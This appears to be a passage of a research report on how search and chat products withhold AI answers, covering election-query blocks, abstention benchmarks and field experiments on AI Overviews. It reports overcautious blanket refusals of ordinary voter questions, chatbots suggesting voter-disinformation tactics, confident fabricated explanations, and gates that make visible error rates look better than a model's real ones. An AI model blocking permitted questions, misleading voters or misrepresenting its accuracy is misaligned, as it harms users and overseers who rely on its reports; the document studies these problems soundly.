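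At least four explanations fit some of the evidence, and each predicts something different about searches that nobody reported.

| Explanation | What further tests should find |
|---|---|
| Political caution | Google withholds answers to other questions that could anger the president, but answers similar ones about foreign leaders |
| Legal risk | The block also covers health claims about other living people, especially those likely to sue |
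| An arbitrary boundary | Over many wordings, Trump and Biden have similar trigger rates |
| Timing | The block follows whoever is in the news and fades with the story |

Political caution drew the most attention as an explanation, partly because YouTube, which Google owns, had agreed that same week to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from the platform. Kennedy (2025), in *Google appears to be throttling AI searches*, quoted The Verge's suggestion that Google might fear the president's response or worry about the accuracy of its summaries on a sensitive subject. Both could be true. The settlement shows that Google had a motive to avoid a dispute, but the lawsuit was about an account suspension, not a claim about anyone's health.

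The settlement is also relevant to legal risk, since Trump had shown that he would sue. But Biden was a living person too, and a false statement that he had dementia could also damage his reputation. A general rule against diagnosing living people would have blocked both searches.

An arbitrary threshold could explain the conflicting overviews if these queries scored close to it. It explains the AI Mode results less well, because three different terms for Trump's condition all produced links and more than one outlet got a summary for Biden.

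Timing is the explanation that best fits Google's statement. Trump was in office, and a speech he gave on the day of The Verge's test had set off new comments about his mental state. Biden had left office in January, and much of the reporting on his health was older and more settled. A rule about current events could therefore produce different results for the two men without naming either. The notice had also appeared in the Australian searches from that spring, most often for political figures and sensitive political topics, which suggests a broader rule that predated the settlement.

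To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to ask the same questions about several current and former leaders, in many wordings, every day before and after a major story. Timing would become a much more convincing explanation if answers about Biden also stopped appearing when his health returned to the news. If answers were missing only for questions about Trump, even in quiet weeks, political caution would become much more convincing. Google's records of when and why it added a rule could settle the matter faster.

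### The election blocks of 2024

Chat assistants normally answer nearly everything, but in 2024 two of them restricted which election questions they would answer. Google began doing this with its Gemini chatbot in March, starting in the United States and India. It attributed the decision to "an abundance of caution on such an important topic", according to Field's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. Google later extended the restrictions to AI Overviews and other generative products, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google just made a major change to its AI search engine*.

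Microsoft's Copilot also began to refuse election prompts that spring, soon after the Dutch broadcaster Nieuwsuur shared findings from researchers it had worked with. The researchers had asked chatbots for campaign strategies for the European Parliament elections. When they asked how to discourage Dutch people from voting, Copilot suggested spreading "deliberately incorrect information" about the European Union through anonymous channels. After Nieuwsuur shared the findings, Gemini refused all ten of the researchers' test prompts.

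Romano, Stanusch and colleagues audited these blocks in July 2024 and reported the results in *Chatbots*. The team, from the nonprofit AI Forensics and two universities, wrote 100 questions that ordinary citizens might ask, half about the European elections and half about the American presidential election. They translated the questions into nine other languages and used Dutch internet addresses to ask Copilot each question twice in each language, for 2,000 queries in all.

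Copilot blocked 502 of the 1,000 queries about the European elections and 542 of the 1,000 about the American one. The blocking rate depended heavily on the language of the question.

| Language | Blocked, European elections | Blocked, US election |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Romanian | Below 30% | 64% |
| German | 28% | 20% |

Each percentage comes from 50 questions asked twice. Even if each question is counted only once, a rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between German and English. Subject matter can't explain it either, because the questions had the same meaning in each language. Microsoft may have tuned its classifier mostly on English, or relied on lists of terms that were more complete in some languages than in others.

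A second test supports the idea that particular words mattered. The researchers took a small set of prompts in five languages and changed only the term for the election. Copilot blocked 98% of prompts about the American election when they used "US presidential" and 84% when they used "US". For the European elections, it blocked 81% with "European parliamentary" and 62% with "Euro".

Gemini was far stricter, blocking 98 of 100 prompts in five languages. The two exceptions were German requests for the latest election news, which Gemini answered with lists of mostly irrelevant YouTube Music links. ChatGPT had no comparable block, and it answered that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do.

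The block on Gemini was outside the language model. The researchers sent ten English prompts directly to three Gemini models through Google's programming interface for developers, and the models refused none of them. One model suggested spreading false claims about registration deadlines. A company can therefore block prompts very strictly in its consumer product while the same family of models answers freely elsewhere.

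Romano and colleagues interpreted a high rate of blocking as effective protection, but their figures measure only how often the product withheld an answer, not how often it was right to do so. A voter who asked a simple question about the rules got the same refusal as someone planning to mislead other voters. The ChatGPT error is a good argument for blocking, since a link to an official page would have served that user better, but the researchers didn't compare the harm from wrong answers with the value of correct ones.

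Three months later, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (*DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, 2025) repeated 50 European election prompts in four languages and found that Copilot's blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Rates were now more consistent across the languages, at roughly 30%, mostly because the highest rates had fallen. The researchers discovered this by chance, and they ran the second round manually, whereas the first had been automated. By the second round the European elections were over, and Microsoft may have relaxed the rule for that reason. AlgorithmWatch, which studied chatbots around three German state elections in 2024, reported that its work had made Copilot's safeguards in German substantially more reliable. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Stanusch and colleagues didn't retest German.

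### What applied during the 2026 midterms

The general blocks of 2024 no longer applied to Gemini or Copilot by the US midterm elections of November 2026. Google's ordinary search results took longer to change, and the evidence about them is less clear.

States United collected 216 Google summaries for basic voting questions in September 2025 and began a second round in late January 2026 (*AI and Elections*, 2026). At first, the second-round summaries in private browser sessions averaged 224.5 words. From about February 2, many election queries returned only a nine-word sentence followed by links. Summaries came back on some dates, including February 10 to 12, then disappeared again. In spot checks, queries on other subjects still got summaries on the same days.

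Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election website. Afterward, none of the link-only responses recommended an official site in words, although the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. States United called the product AI Overviews, but the new format, a short sentence followed by about ten links, closely resembles what other testers had seen in AI Mode, so the change may have been in either product.

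States United also asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The response mentioned accuracy and making AI search easier to monetize, and the organization treated this as Google's rationale. The response is poor evidence of Google's reasons, because a language model lacks reliable information about why its developer changed a product and can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

By June, the products had diverged in how they handled elections. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports a quick test in which Google's default search still left out AI content on elections, while Gemini and AI Mode answered questions about them. Microsoft had published no updated policy for the midterms.

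Google announced a broader approach on September 9. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, wrote that the company was adding election information tools to AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app, with data from state and local governments and live results from the Associated Press. She did not mention a general block. Google's standing policy, *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, promises AI features only "in some instances", which allows Google to withhold many AI answers.

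AI products answered election questions that fall. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, described 151,872 responses about 63 closely contested races, collected from seven products, including Copilot, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The responses show that none of these products had a complete ban, but not how many questions went unanswered. On the eve of the vote, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

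De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put voting questions about ten states to six models in June and rated 84% of Gemini's English answers accurate and complete. They used a programming interface for Gemini, a route that had bypassed Google's election block entirely in 2024, so their results measure the model's accuracy and not whether the Gemini app blocks election questions. Across all six models, they rated 71% of English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones.

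### The 2020 election in AI Mode

On October 27 and 28, 2026, in the last week of the campaign, users in the United States found that AI Mode would name Donald Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but would not name the winner in 2020. For 2020, it referred them to the Federal Election Commission. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that one writer ran the 2020 and 2024 queries about a minute apart, changing a single digit. When Katz (2026) tested both products for *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, the Gemini app named Joe Biden.

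Google blamed a "technical gap". It said its systems check election responses against news articles or Associated Press data for recent elections, and against historical records for older ones. Neither check covered the 2020 result or the 2022 Senate races. By the evening of October 28, AI Mode was naming Biden as the winner in 2020.

This is an unusually specific disclosure of a check for one topic. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, guessed that the check had broken and that AI Mode sent people elsewhere because it couldn't verify the answer. If so, withholding the answer was what a cautious design should do when a check fails, but the result was embarrassing because the winner of the 2020 election is not in doubt.

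Some evidence supports Google's account. The first screenshot to circulate showed AI Mode declining to answer whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for reelection. The user posted it well before Google mentioned the Senate races. Murkowski last ran in 2022, and someone writing a rule to please Trump would have had little reason to cover her.

Google didn't explain why location mattered. Molloy reported that Ars Technica got direct answers through connections in Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada, and a Fast Company writer in Britain got Biden's name until she switched her connection to the United States. Perhaps the verification step ran only for American users. That would be equally consistent with a technical fault or a deliberate rule for one country, and only Google has the records needed to determine which it was.

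### What a single test misses

A single search can show that a harmful answer exists, and the liver overview could have misled a patient even if it rarely appeared. Claims about unequal treatment require more searches because they compare two rates, and one search for each person is weak evidence of either rate.

Suppose Google showed an overview at random on half of all searches about each of two politicians. A reporter who searched once for each would have a 25% chance of getting an overview for the first and none for the second. If ten reporters tried this, the chance that at least one saw that pattern would be about 94%. Anyone who saw it would have a story, while the rest would probably publish nothing. If a reporter instead searched ten times for each politician, getting an overview every time for the first and never for the second would happen by luck only about once in a million attempts.

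Real decisions are more consistent than random ones, as the repeated trending searches showed. Repeating a prompt would expose random variation, but a classifier with an arbitrary boundary can give the same odd result every time, so testers also need to vary the wording. Stanusch and colleagues recommend running each prompt at least twice, in a private window of a clean browser and in a new conversation.

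That procedure controls for account history but doesn't measure its effect. States United tried to measure it with a Google account that had a history of reading material skeptical of elections. All 79 responses from that account contained only links, but the team collected them all on or after the day the format changed, so either personalization or the format change could explain the result. Running the two kinds of session side by side would have avoided this problem.

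Location can mislead in a similar way. MobileSyrup, a Canadian site, got no overviews about either president, which could be due to a rule for Canada, a change after the first reports, or chance. Its reporter suspected that the publicity had already affected the results. Any later test of a famous query is open to the same doubt, because the company knows about the coverage and the search results now include it.

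Bias in the choice of examples is harder to correct. People share searches that look scandalous, and journalists investigate what people share. Searches that treat two politicians the same way rarely get posted. Someone who checked a hundred pairs of names might find several that favored Trump, several that favored Biden and a large majority with no difference, but the public would probably hear about only one of those groups. A tester can guard against this by writing down the full list of queries before running any of them, then publishing every result.

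## Experiments on model honesty and what gating does to it

A gate can block a bad answer, and a model can avoid giving one by abstaining. If models reliably abstained when they didn't know the answer, a gate would have far fewer bad answers to block. Experiments show that many models guess instead, which affects how a company should design a gate and how far users can trust the answers that pass it.

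### Whether models abstain when they should

Suppose a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that, like this one, have no definite answer. Some left out a key detail, while others relied on a false premise, asked for an opinion or concerned events after the model's training.

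The researchers counted any response that avoided a definite answer as abstention, including a request for more detail. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known mysteries to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall. Another language model graded the responses and was right about 88% of the time on a hand-checked sample, so small differences between models mean little.

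Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less on math and science problems, the main subjects of reasoning training. Their reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

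A gate could in principle read the reasoning and act on those doubts. But when Kirichenko and colleagues let their grader see the reasoning as well as the answer, it also mistook more good answers for abstentions, especially from a model trained to question itself at length. A simpler method, giving the model standing instructions that described when to abstain, raised recall without much loss of precision.

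Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have shown some of the same weaknesses. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) describes a test of six image-reading models on 6,069 pictures, each paired with an instruction for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. In OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort again reduced abstention. Robot instructions are quite different from search queries, so these results are only indirect evidence about search.

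### The incentive to guess

One explanation is that standard tests reward guessing. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know".

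They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering beats abstaining when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

This simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. The display rule for search gives the same thresholds if a right answer is worth 1 and the links are worth nothing. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds no clear answer.

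The later version of the argument, published in *Nature*, adds an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. They then tried a simple check in which each model answered twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The published scores imply these approximate results:

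| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 55% → 63% |

All four models would score lower with the check on a leaderboard that ranks models by the share of questions they get right, even though the check removed between a third and two-thirds of their errors. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score. Stating the rule alone did not make the models decline often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

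The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix, but it doesn't show that leaderboards caused the guessing. AbstentionBench provides some evidence on that by testing versions of the open Tülu 3 models saved at successive stages of training. Abstention generally improved in the early stages but got worse after the last one, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as right. That fits the explanation, although it comes from a single family of models.

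The agreement check works much like a late stage of a gate. A search company could run it outside the answering model, but it would have to generate and compare two answers for every query.

### Results for models from late 2026

Some recent models abstain much better. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall in subjects such as law, health and software, which models take without searching the web. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining isn't penalized. The prompt, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

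In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from *AA-Omniscience* that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The leading models still do far better than the leaders of 2025. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.

The two models reach those scores in very different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest share of any model, so its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong. That means it gave a wrong answer to roughly 70% of the questions it didn't get right. The same rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose results work out to about 59% right and 5% wrong, with the rest unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%.

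Which behavior is better depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer counts as 1 unit of benefit, Claude's extra right answers outweigh its extra wrong ones only when a wrong answer does less than about 0.54 units of harm. That might be a reasonable assumption for a question about a stain, but it clearly isn't for one about a drug dose. A search company using a model like Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore need a stricter accuracy check than one using Gemini 4 Carbon, assuming the models behave similarly once they have search results to read.

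Abstaining too often is also a problem. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini declined 49.67% of its questions about people, places and other entities, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%. It recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model also explains how to find reliable information. A search engine that shows links instead of a summary provides that help, but it doesn't tell the user that the system had low confidence.

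### How retrieved pages and an outside signal change the results

AI Overviews summarize web pages, so the more relevant question for search is whether a model abstains when those pages don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study carried out partly at Google, tested this. In the study, retrieved text is sufficient if it contains everything a reader would need for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

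The researchers had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro label text as sufficient or insufficient. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used it to study answers to questions from three datasets, with and without retrieved text.

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
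| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this drop is welcome, since the retrieved text let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the text was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident. If so, retrieving pages for a data void could make the model less likely to abstain.

Withholding the answer whenever the pages are insufficient would discard many correct answers, because the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. These correct answers sometimes came from training data, from filling a small gap in the text, or from a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question.

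A smaller model classified the text as sufficient or insufficient, and the answering model estimated the probability that its answer was right. The researchers therefore combined these two signals into one score using logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and the system answered only if the score exceeded a threshold.

At most levels of coverage, the combined score gave higher accuracy among the answered questions than the model's confidence alone. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions based on Wikipedia, the gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage and over 10% for Gemma 27B, a smaller Google model, when the threshold was strict. On a harder dataset, where Gemma got only 18.4% of the questions right, the outside signal did not improve accuracy.

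The design also uses an outside check that leaves the answering model unchanged, which avoids the problem Joren and colleagues found when they tried training models to say "I don't know". The trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. For Mistral 3, the training could increase abstention, but the model then gave fewer right answers.

It wouldn't have stopped the answer about eating rocks, however, because the definition of sufficient text allows the text to be wrong.

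### How a gate can flatter a model

A company can lower the error rate users see without improving the model by hiding its answers to hard queries. Suppose a model gets 20% of 200 hard queries wrong and 2% of 800 easy ones wrong. A gate then hides the answers to 150 of the hard queries, chosen regardless of whether the answers are right.

| | Hard answers shown | Easy answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Visible error rate |
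|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 200 | 800 | 40 + 16 = 56 | 5.6% |
| 150 hard answers hidden | 50 | 800 | 10 + 16 = 26 | About 3.1% |

The visible error rate falls by nearly half, but the model is still just as likely to get a hard question wrong. Users benefit from seeing 30 fewer wrong answers, but they also lose 120 right ones. The 3.1% figure is accurate for the product but would be misleading as a description of the model, especially if the same model answers the hidden queries in another product. If all 150 users repeated their searches in a chatbot with no gate, they would get the 30 wrong answers there, and the search engine's error rate would still be 3.1%.

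A gate can also raise the error rate that users see. Google aims to withhold overviews that add little to the ordinary results, and many of the affected queries are probably easy. If the gate in the example hid 400 easy answers and no hard ones, users would see 48 wrong answers out of 600, or 8%. An outside auditor who graded only the visible overviews could then overestimate the model's error rate.

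The calculation follows from its assumptions, but public data show only part of the effect in a real product. In the baby-care and pregnancy audit, about 2.4% of all overview texts had low relevance to the question, compared with about 0.8% of those Google displayed. These figures measure relevance rather than accuracy, and Google hasn't published error rates for hidden and visible answers. In April 2025, Google repeated to Android Authority that the accuracy of overviews was "on par with" that of features such as featured snippets (*Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?*, 2025). This comparison reveals little about the underlying model without figures for coverage and for the answers Google withheld.

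A model's own abstention can also complicate comparisons. In KGHaluBench, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the subject accurately 38.80% of the time. Llama described it wrongly 30.00% of the time and Gemma 58.67%, mainly because Llama declined to answer far more often. The two were about equally knowledgeable on this measure, but Llama was better at withholding bad answers. In a search product, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the model or the gate had withheld an answer.

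### Engagement and honest answers

Search Engine Land reported that Google stops showing the kinds of AI overview that users ignore. This could work against honest answers, because users may find little to interact with in an answer that admits the evidence is weak.

Suppose, for example, that a search engine tests summaries on questions about whether supplements improve memory, and drops the summaries if fewer than 5% of users engage with them. An honest model writes that no good studies support most of the products, and 3% of users engage. A less careful model describes the supposed benefits of each product, and 9% engage. The gate would keep the misleading summaries and drop the honest ones, so users of the honest model would get only links, some of which might lead to shops selling the supplements.

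If the company also used engagement to choose between the two models, it would pick the less careful one. Kalai and colleagues identified a similar incentive in benchmarks, but here it would come from users' reactions instead of test scores.

The effect could also go the other way, because a reader who learns that the evidence is weak might open several sources to check, which would count as engagement. Google has other measures too, including feedback buttons and its own reviews of answers, and could use these to keep showing a useful summary that few people click on.

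No direct public evidence shows that any of this has happened. Google hasn't released engagement figures that separate cautious summaries from confident ones. The hypothetical could explain the low trigger rate for traditional Chinese medicine, but deliberate caution about disputed treatments could explain it equally well. A good test would randomly assign users to see either a cautious or a confident summary of the same evidence, then check whether the gate came to show one kind more often. Only Google could run this test on real searches.

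### Invented idioms

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type a made-up saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation of it. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that the overview interpreted it as meaning that you can't trick the same person twice. Android Authority's reporter got similarly confident explanations for invented phrases, even though one results page also included a notice that Google had found no results for the exact wording.

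After the rocks answer in May 2024, Google tried to prevent this kind of error by building better detection of nonsensical queries. Google (2024) also wrote that its updates cover broad sets of queries, including ones it hasn't seen yet, rather than individual queries. Invented idioms were a fair test of that approach because nobody had searched for them before. Futurism pointed out that these idioms were still getting overviews almost a year after the product launched.

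Google told Android Authority that its systems look for the most relevant results they can find for a nonsensical search, and that an overview will sometimes appear "in an effort to provide helpful context". It also said it had made improvements to limit overviews on data voids. These aims conflict. An invented saying is a very clear case of a data void, so a gate that strictly followed the second aim would have shown links instead of an overview.

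The overview's interpretation of the badger saying was sensible, and someone who heard a friend use the phrase might guess the same meaning. But the overview wrongly presented this guess as the established meaning of a real idiom. An honest answer could have said that the phrase didn't seem to be in use and then offered the same interpretation, which might have been more helpful than a page of unrelated links.

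A larger experiment suggests that the form of the question contributed to the mistake. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names to create 62,411 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked six open models about each remaining name in several ways. The models treated the thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what its name meant. A search for an invented saying plus "meaning" takes the second form.

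Rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The more cautious models also tended to abstain more often when asked about things that do exist, so some of their good results came from a general reluctance to answer. The models in this test had no search results to read, unlike the one behind AI Overviews.

These results make it plausible that the decision to show an overview makes the model more likely to invent something. By the time the model starts to write, the system has found some loosely related pages and requested a summary. Joren and colleagues found that retrieved text made models abstain less, and Jung and Gonen found that questions that assume something exists draw more false explanations. But nobody outside Google has tested the effect of the decision itself, and the same model might have explained the badger saying just as confidently in a chatbot. To test it,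 researchers would need to give a model the same query and pages twice, once with an instruction to write a summary and once with the option of writing nothing.

A late check could have helped in either case. The search engine had already found no pages containing the phrase, which was good evidence that the overview shouldn't describe it as a known saying.

### What users learn when an answer is missing

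When Google withholds an overview, most users see only links. A few see a notice that no overview is available, but the notice doesn't include the reason, which would affect what they should do next. If the system found no reliable sources, they should be wary of the links too. If it avoids the topic for political reasons, the links may be good. If something malfunctioned, they could try again later.

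Some AI developers hold their models to a higher standard of openness. Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. This applies even when a business using Claude has restricted the topics it may discuss. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should also be open about declining all or part of a task. On factual questions, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, according to a summary by Kalai and colleagues.

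Both documents cover what a model writes. If a trigger classifier blocks a query before it reaches the model, the model can't tell the user anything, even if it has been trained to be honest. A company could follow all its own rules for models and still leave users without an explanation. If the same principle applied to the whole product, the page would have to show users a notice that the system had declined to answer.

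Search engines have a partial excuse for not telling users when they withhold an AI overview, because the links already give users somewhere else to look. A notice on every page without an overview would also be tiresome, since most searches, such as one for a football team's name, don't need an overview. A notice would be more useful when the system withheld an answer because of low confidence or a sensitive topic. A general phrase such as "few reliable sources found" would reveal little to someone trying to get around the rules.

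When a company gives no official reason, some users ask the AI why, as States United did when Google's election summaries changed. But an unpublished rule is unlikely to be in the answering model's training data.

Models often invent an answer when they don't know the real one. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different wrong expansions, including a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". None of the chatbots had searched the web. A diagram in the article gives one intended answer, the Production Guild of Great Britain. No published experiment has compared models' explanations of a gate's decisions with the company's records, so we don't know how often models invent those explanations. A company could prevent this by giving the model the real reason or instructing it to say that it doesn't know.

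### Disclaimers that few readers may see

Google often shows risky health answers and relies on a warning instead of withholding them. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, published in the Guardian in February 2026, Gregory reported that no disclaimer appeared when Google first presented medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner's version, published under the same title, Google did not dispute this or the finding that the warnings sit below the overview in smaller, lighter type.

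Pat Pataranutaporn, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the newspaper in remarks quoted by MIT News that a disclaimer can interrupt a reader's automatic trust and encourage more critical reading. A warning below the answer may come too late. His argument is reasonable, but the reporting shows only where the disclaimers were, not how many people read them or changed their behavior as a result. In August 2026, Google began displaying some overviews fully expanded, which may also have affected what users see first.

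The placement of a warning matters for the gate because a warning that users read is a reason to accept more risk. Take the earlier example of a drug dose, where a wrong answer does 50 units of harm, a right one is worth 1 and links are worth 0.2. Suppose that reading a warning halves the harm. If everyone read it, the system could show answers with up to a 3.1% chance of being wrong. If only one user in ten read it, the limit would be about 1.6%, almost the same as with no warning. A company that set its threshold by assuming everyone reads the warning would then accept nearly twice the risk of error that it should.

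## Experiments on users who see or do not see AI answers

To set a threshold well, a company needs to know how showing an AI answer affects users. Researchers can measure this by randomly showing answers to some people and hiding them from others. The differences between the groups could help the company estimate the benefits and harms in its display rule. Audits can't measure these effects because they use automated searches, and no one reads the results.

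### The Agarwal and Sen field experiment

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Agarwal and Sen built a Chrome extension that removed AI Overviews from Google's results pages for a randomly chosen group of users and moved the other results up to fill the space. Google still determined which searches qualified for an overview.

In January 2026, researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Of the 1,065 participants, 396 saw Google as usual, 374 had AI Overviews hidden, and 295 were sent to AI Mode for every search. The preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), gave a target of about 1,500 participants.

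The two main groups made 70,132 searches in two weeks, and about 42% of those searches qualified for an overview. Agarwal and Sen counted organic clicks, which are clicks on unpaid links to outside websites.

| | Google as usual | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that qualified: organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that qualified: share with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
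| Other searches: organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other searches: share with no organic click | 50% | 47% |

Showing an AI overview cut organic clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without an organic click by a third. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the extension had no overview to hide, and the small differences between the groups were consistent with chance. A June revision of the study changed the two estimates to 39.8% and 34.5%, according to PPC Land. Publishers have cited such losses in legal complaints against Google.

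Across all searches, with or without an overview, clicks fell from 0.64 to 0.52 per search, or about 19%. Showing overviews on more searches would probably reduce clicks further, but the amount would depend on which searches were added. In the revised study, Agarwal and Sen found a large effect for searches seeking information, but couldn't distinguish the effect from zero for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or completing a task such as a purchase.

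The effect also came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Hiding these overviews raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding lower ones made no measurable difference. A product might therefore be able to show a less certain answer further down, as DuckDuckGo does, without taking many clicks from other websites. However, Google chose where each overview appeared, so the searches with lower overviews may have been different to begin with.

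Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left quickly. Google, by contrast, has argued that people who click after seeing an overview make higher-quality visits. The group without overviews clicked more, and the extra clicks made up about 40% of its clicks on qualifying searches. If most of them had been worthless, that group's averages should have been noticeably worse.

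At the end, participants rated the quality of the information, how easy it was to find, and their satisfaction with Google Search. Both groups averaged about 4 out of 5 on all three. Over 95% of participants either hadn't noticed a change to their search pages or weren't sure.

Overviews may have helped a little in ways people forgot. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal acknowledged that a survey after two weeks could miss small gains in convenience. The survey could detect large changes, since people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. Many others in that group had already removed the extension or found a way around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

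Satisfaction, like engagement, is a poor measure of accuracy. An average effect of zero on satisfaction could result from good overviews improving some searches and bad ones making others worse. In that case, a better trigger classifier would still help.

All the participants searched on desktop computers, and the experiment ended before Google's overhaul of Search in 2026. But the effect held over a longer period. After the first two weeks, the researchers swapped the two main groups, and clicks again rose when the extension hid the overviews.

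### Browsing data from March 2025

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study, used a month of browsing records from 900 American adults. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

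These figures compare different searches, and Google's classifiers determined which ones got an overview. Someone who asks when the clocks change may need only one line of text, while someone who types a shop's name probably wants to visit its website. Click rates for those two searches would differ even if overviews had no effect. The researchers adjusted for the query's length and form and for each person's habits, and the association remained. But they couldn't adjust for every input to Google's classifiers, and they made no causal claim.

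In the field experiment, among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an overview had 40% fewer organic clicks than searches without one, close to the 38% from the randomized comparison. The share of searches with no organic click differed by 22 percentage points in the simple comparison and 18 in the randomized one. A study based only on browsing data would therefore have slightly overestimated the effect of overviews in this sample. The error could have been larger in March 2025, when Google showed overviews more selectively, on only about 18% of the searches in the Pew data.

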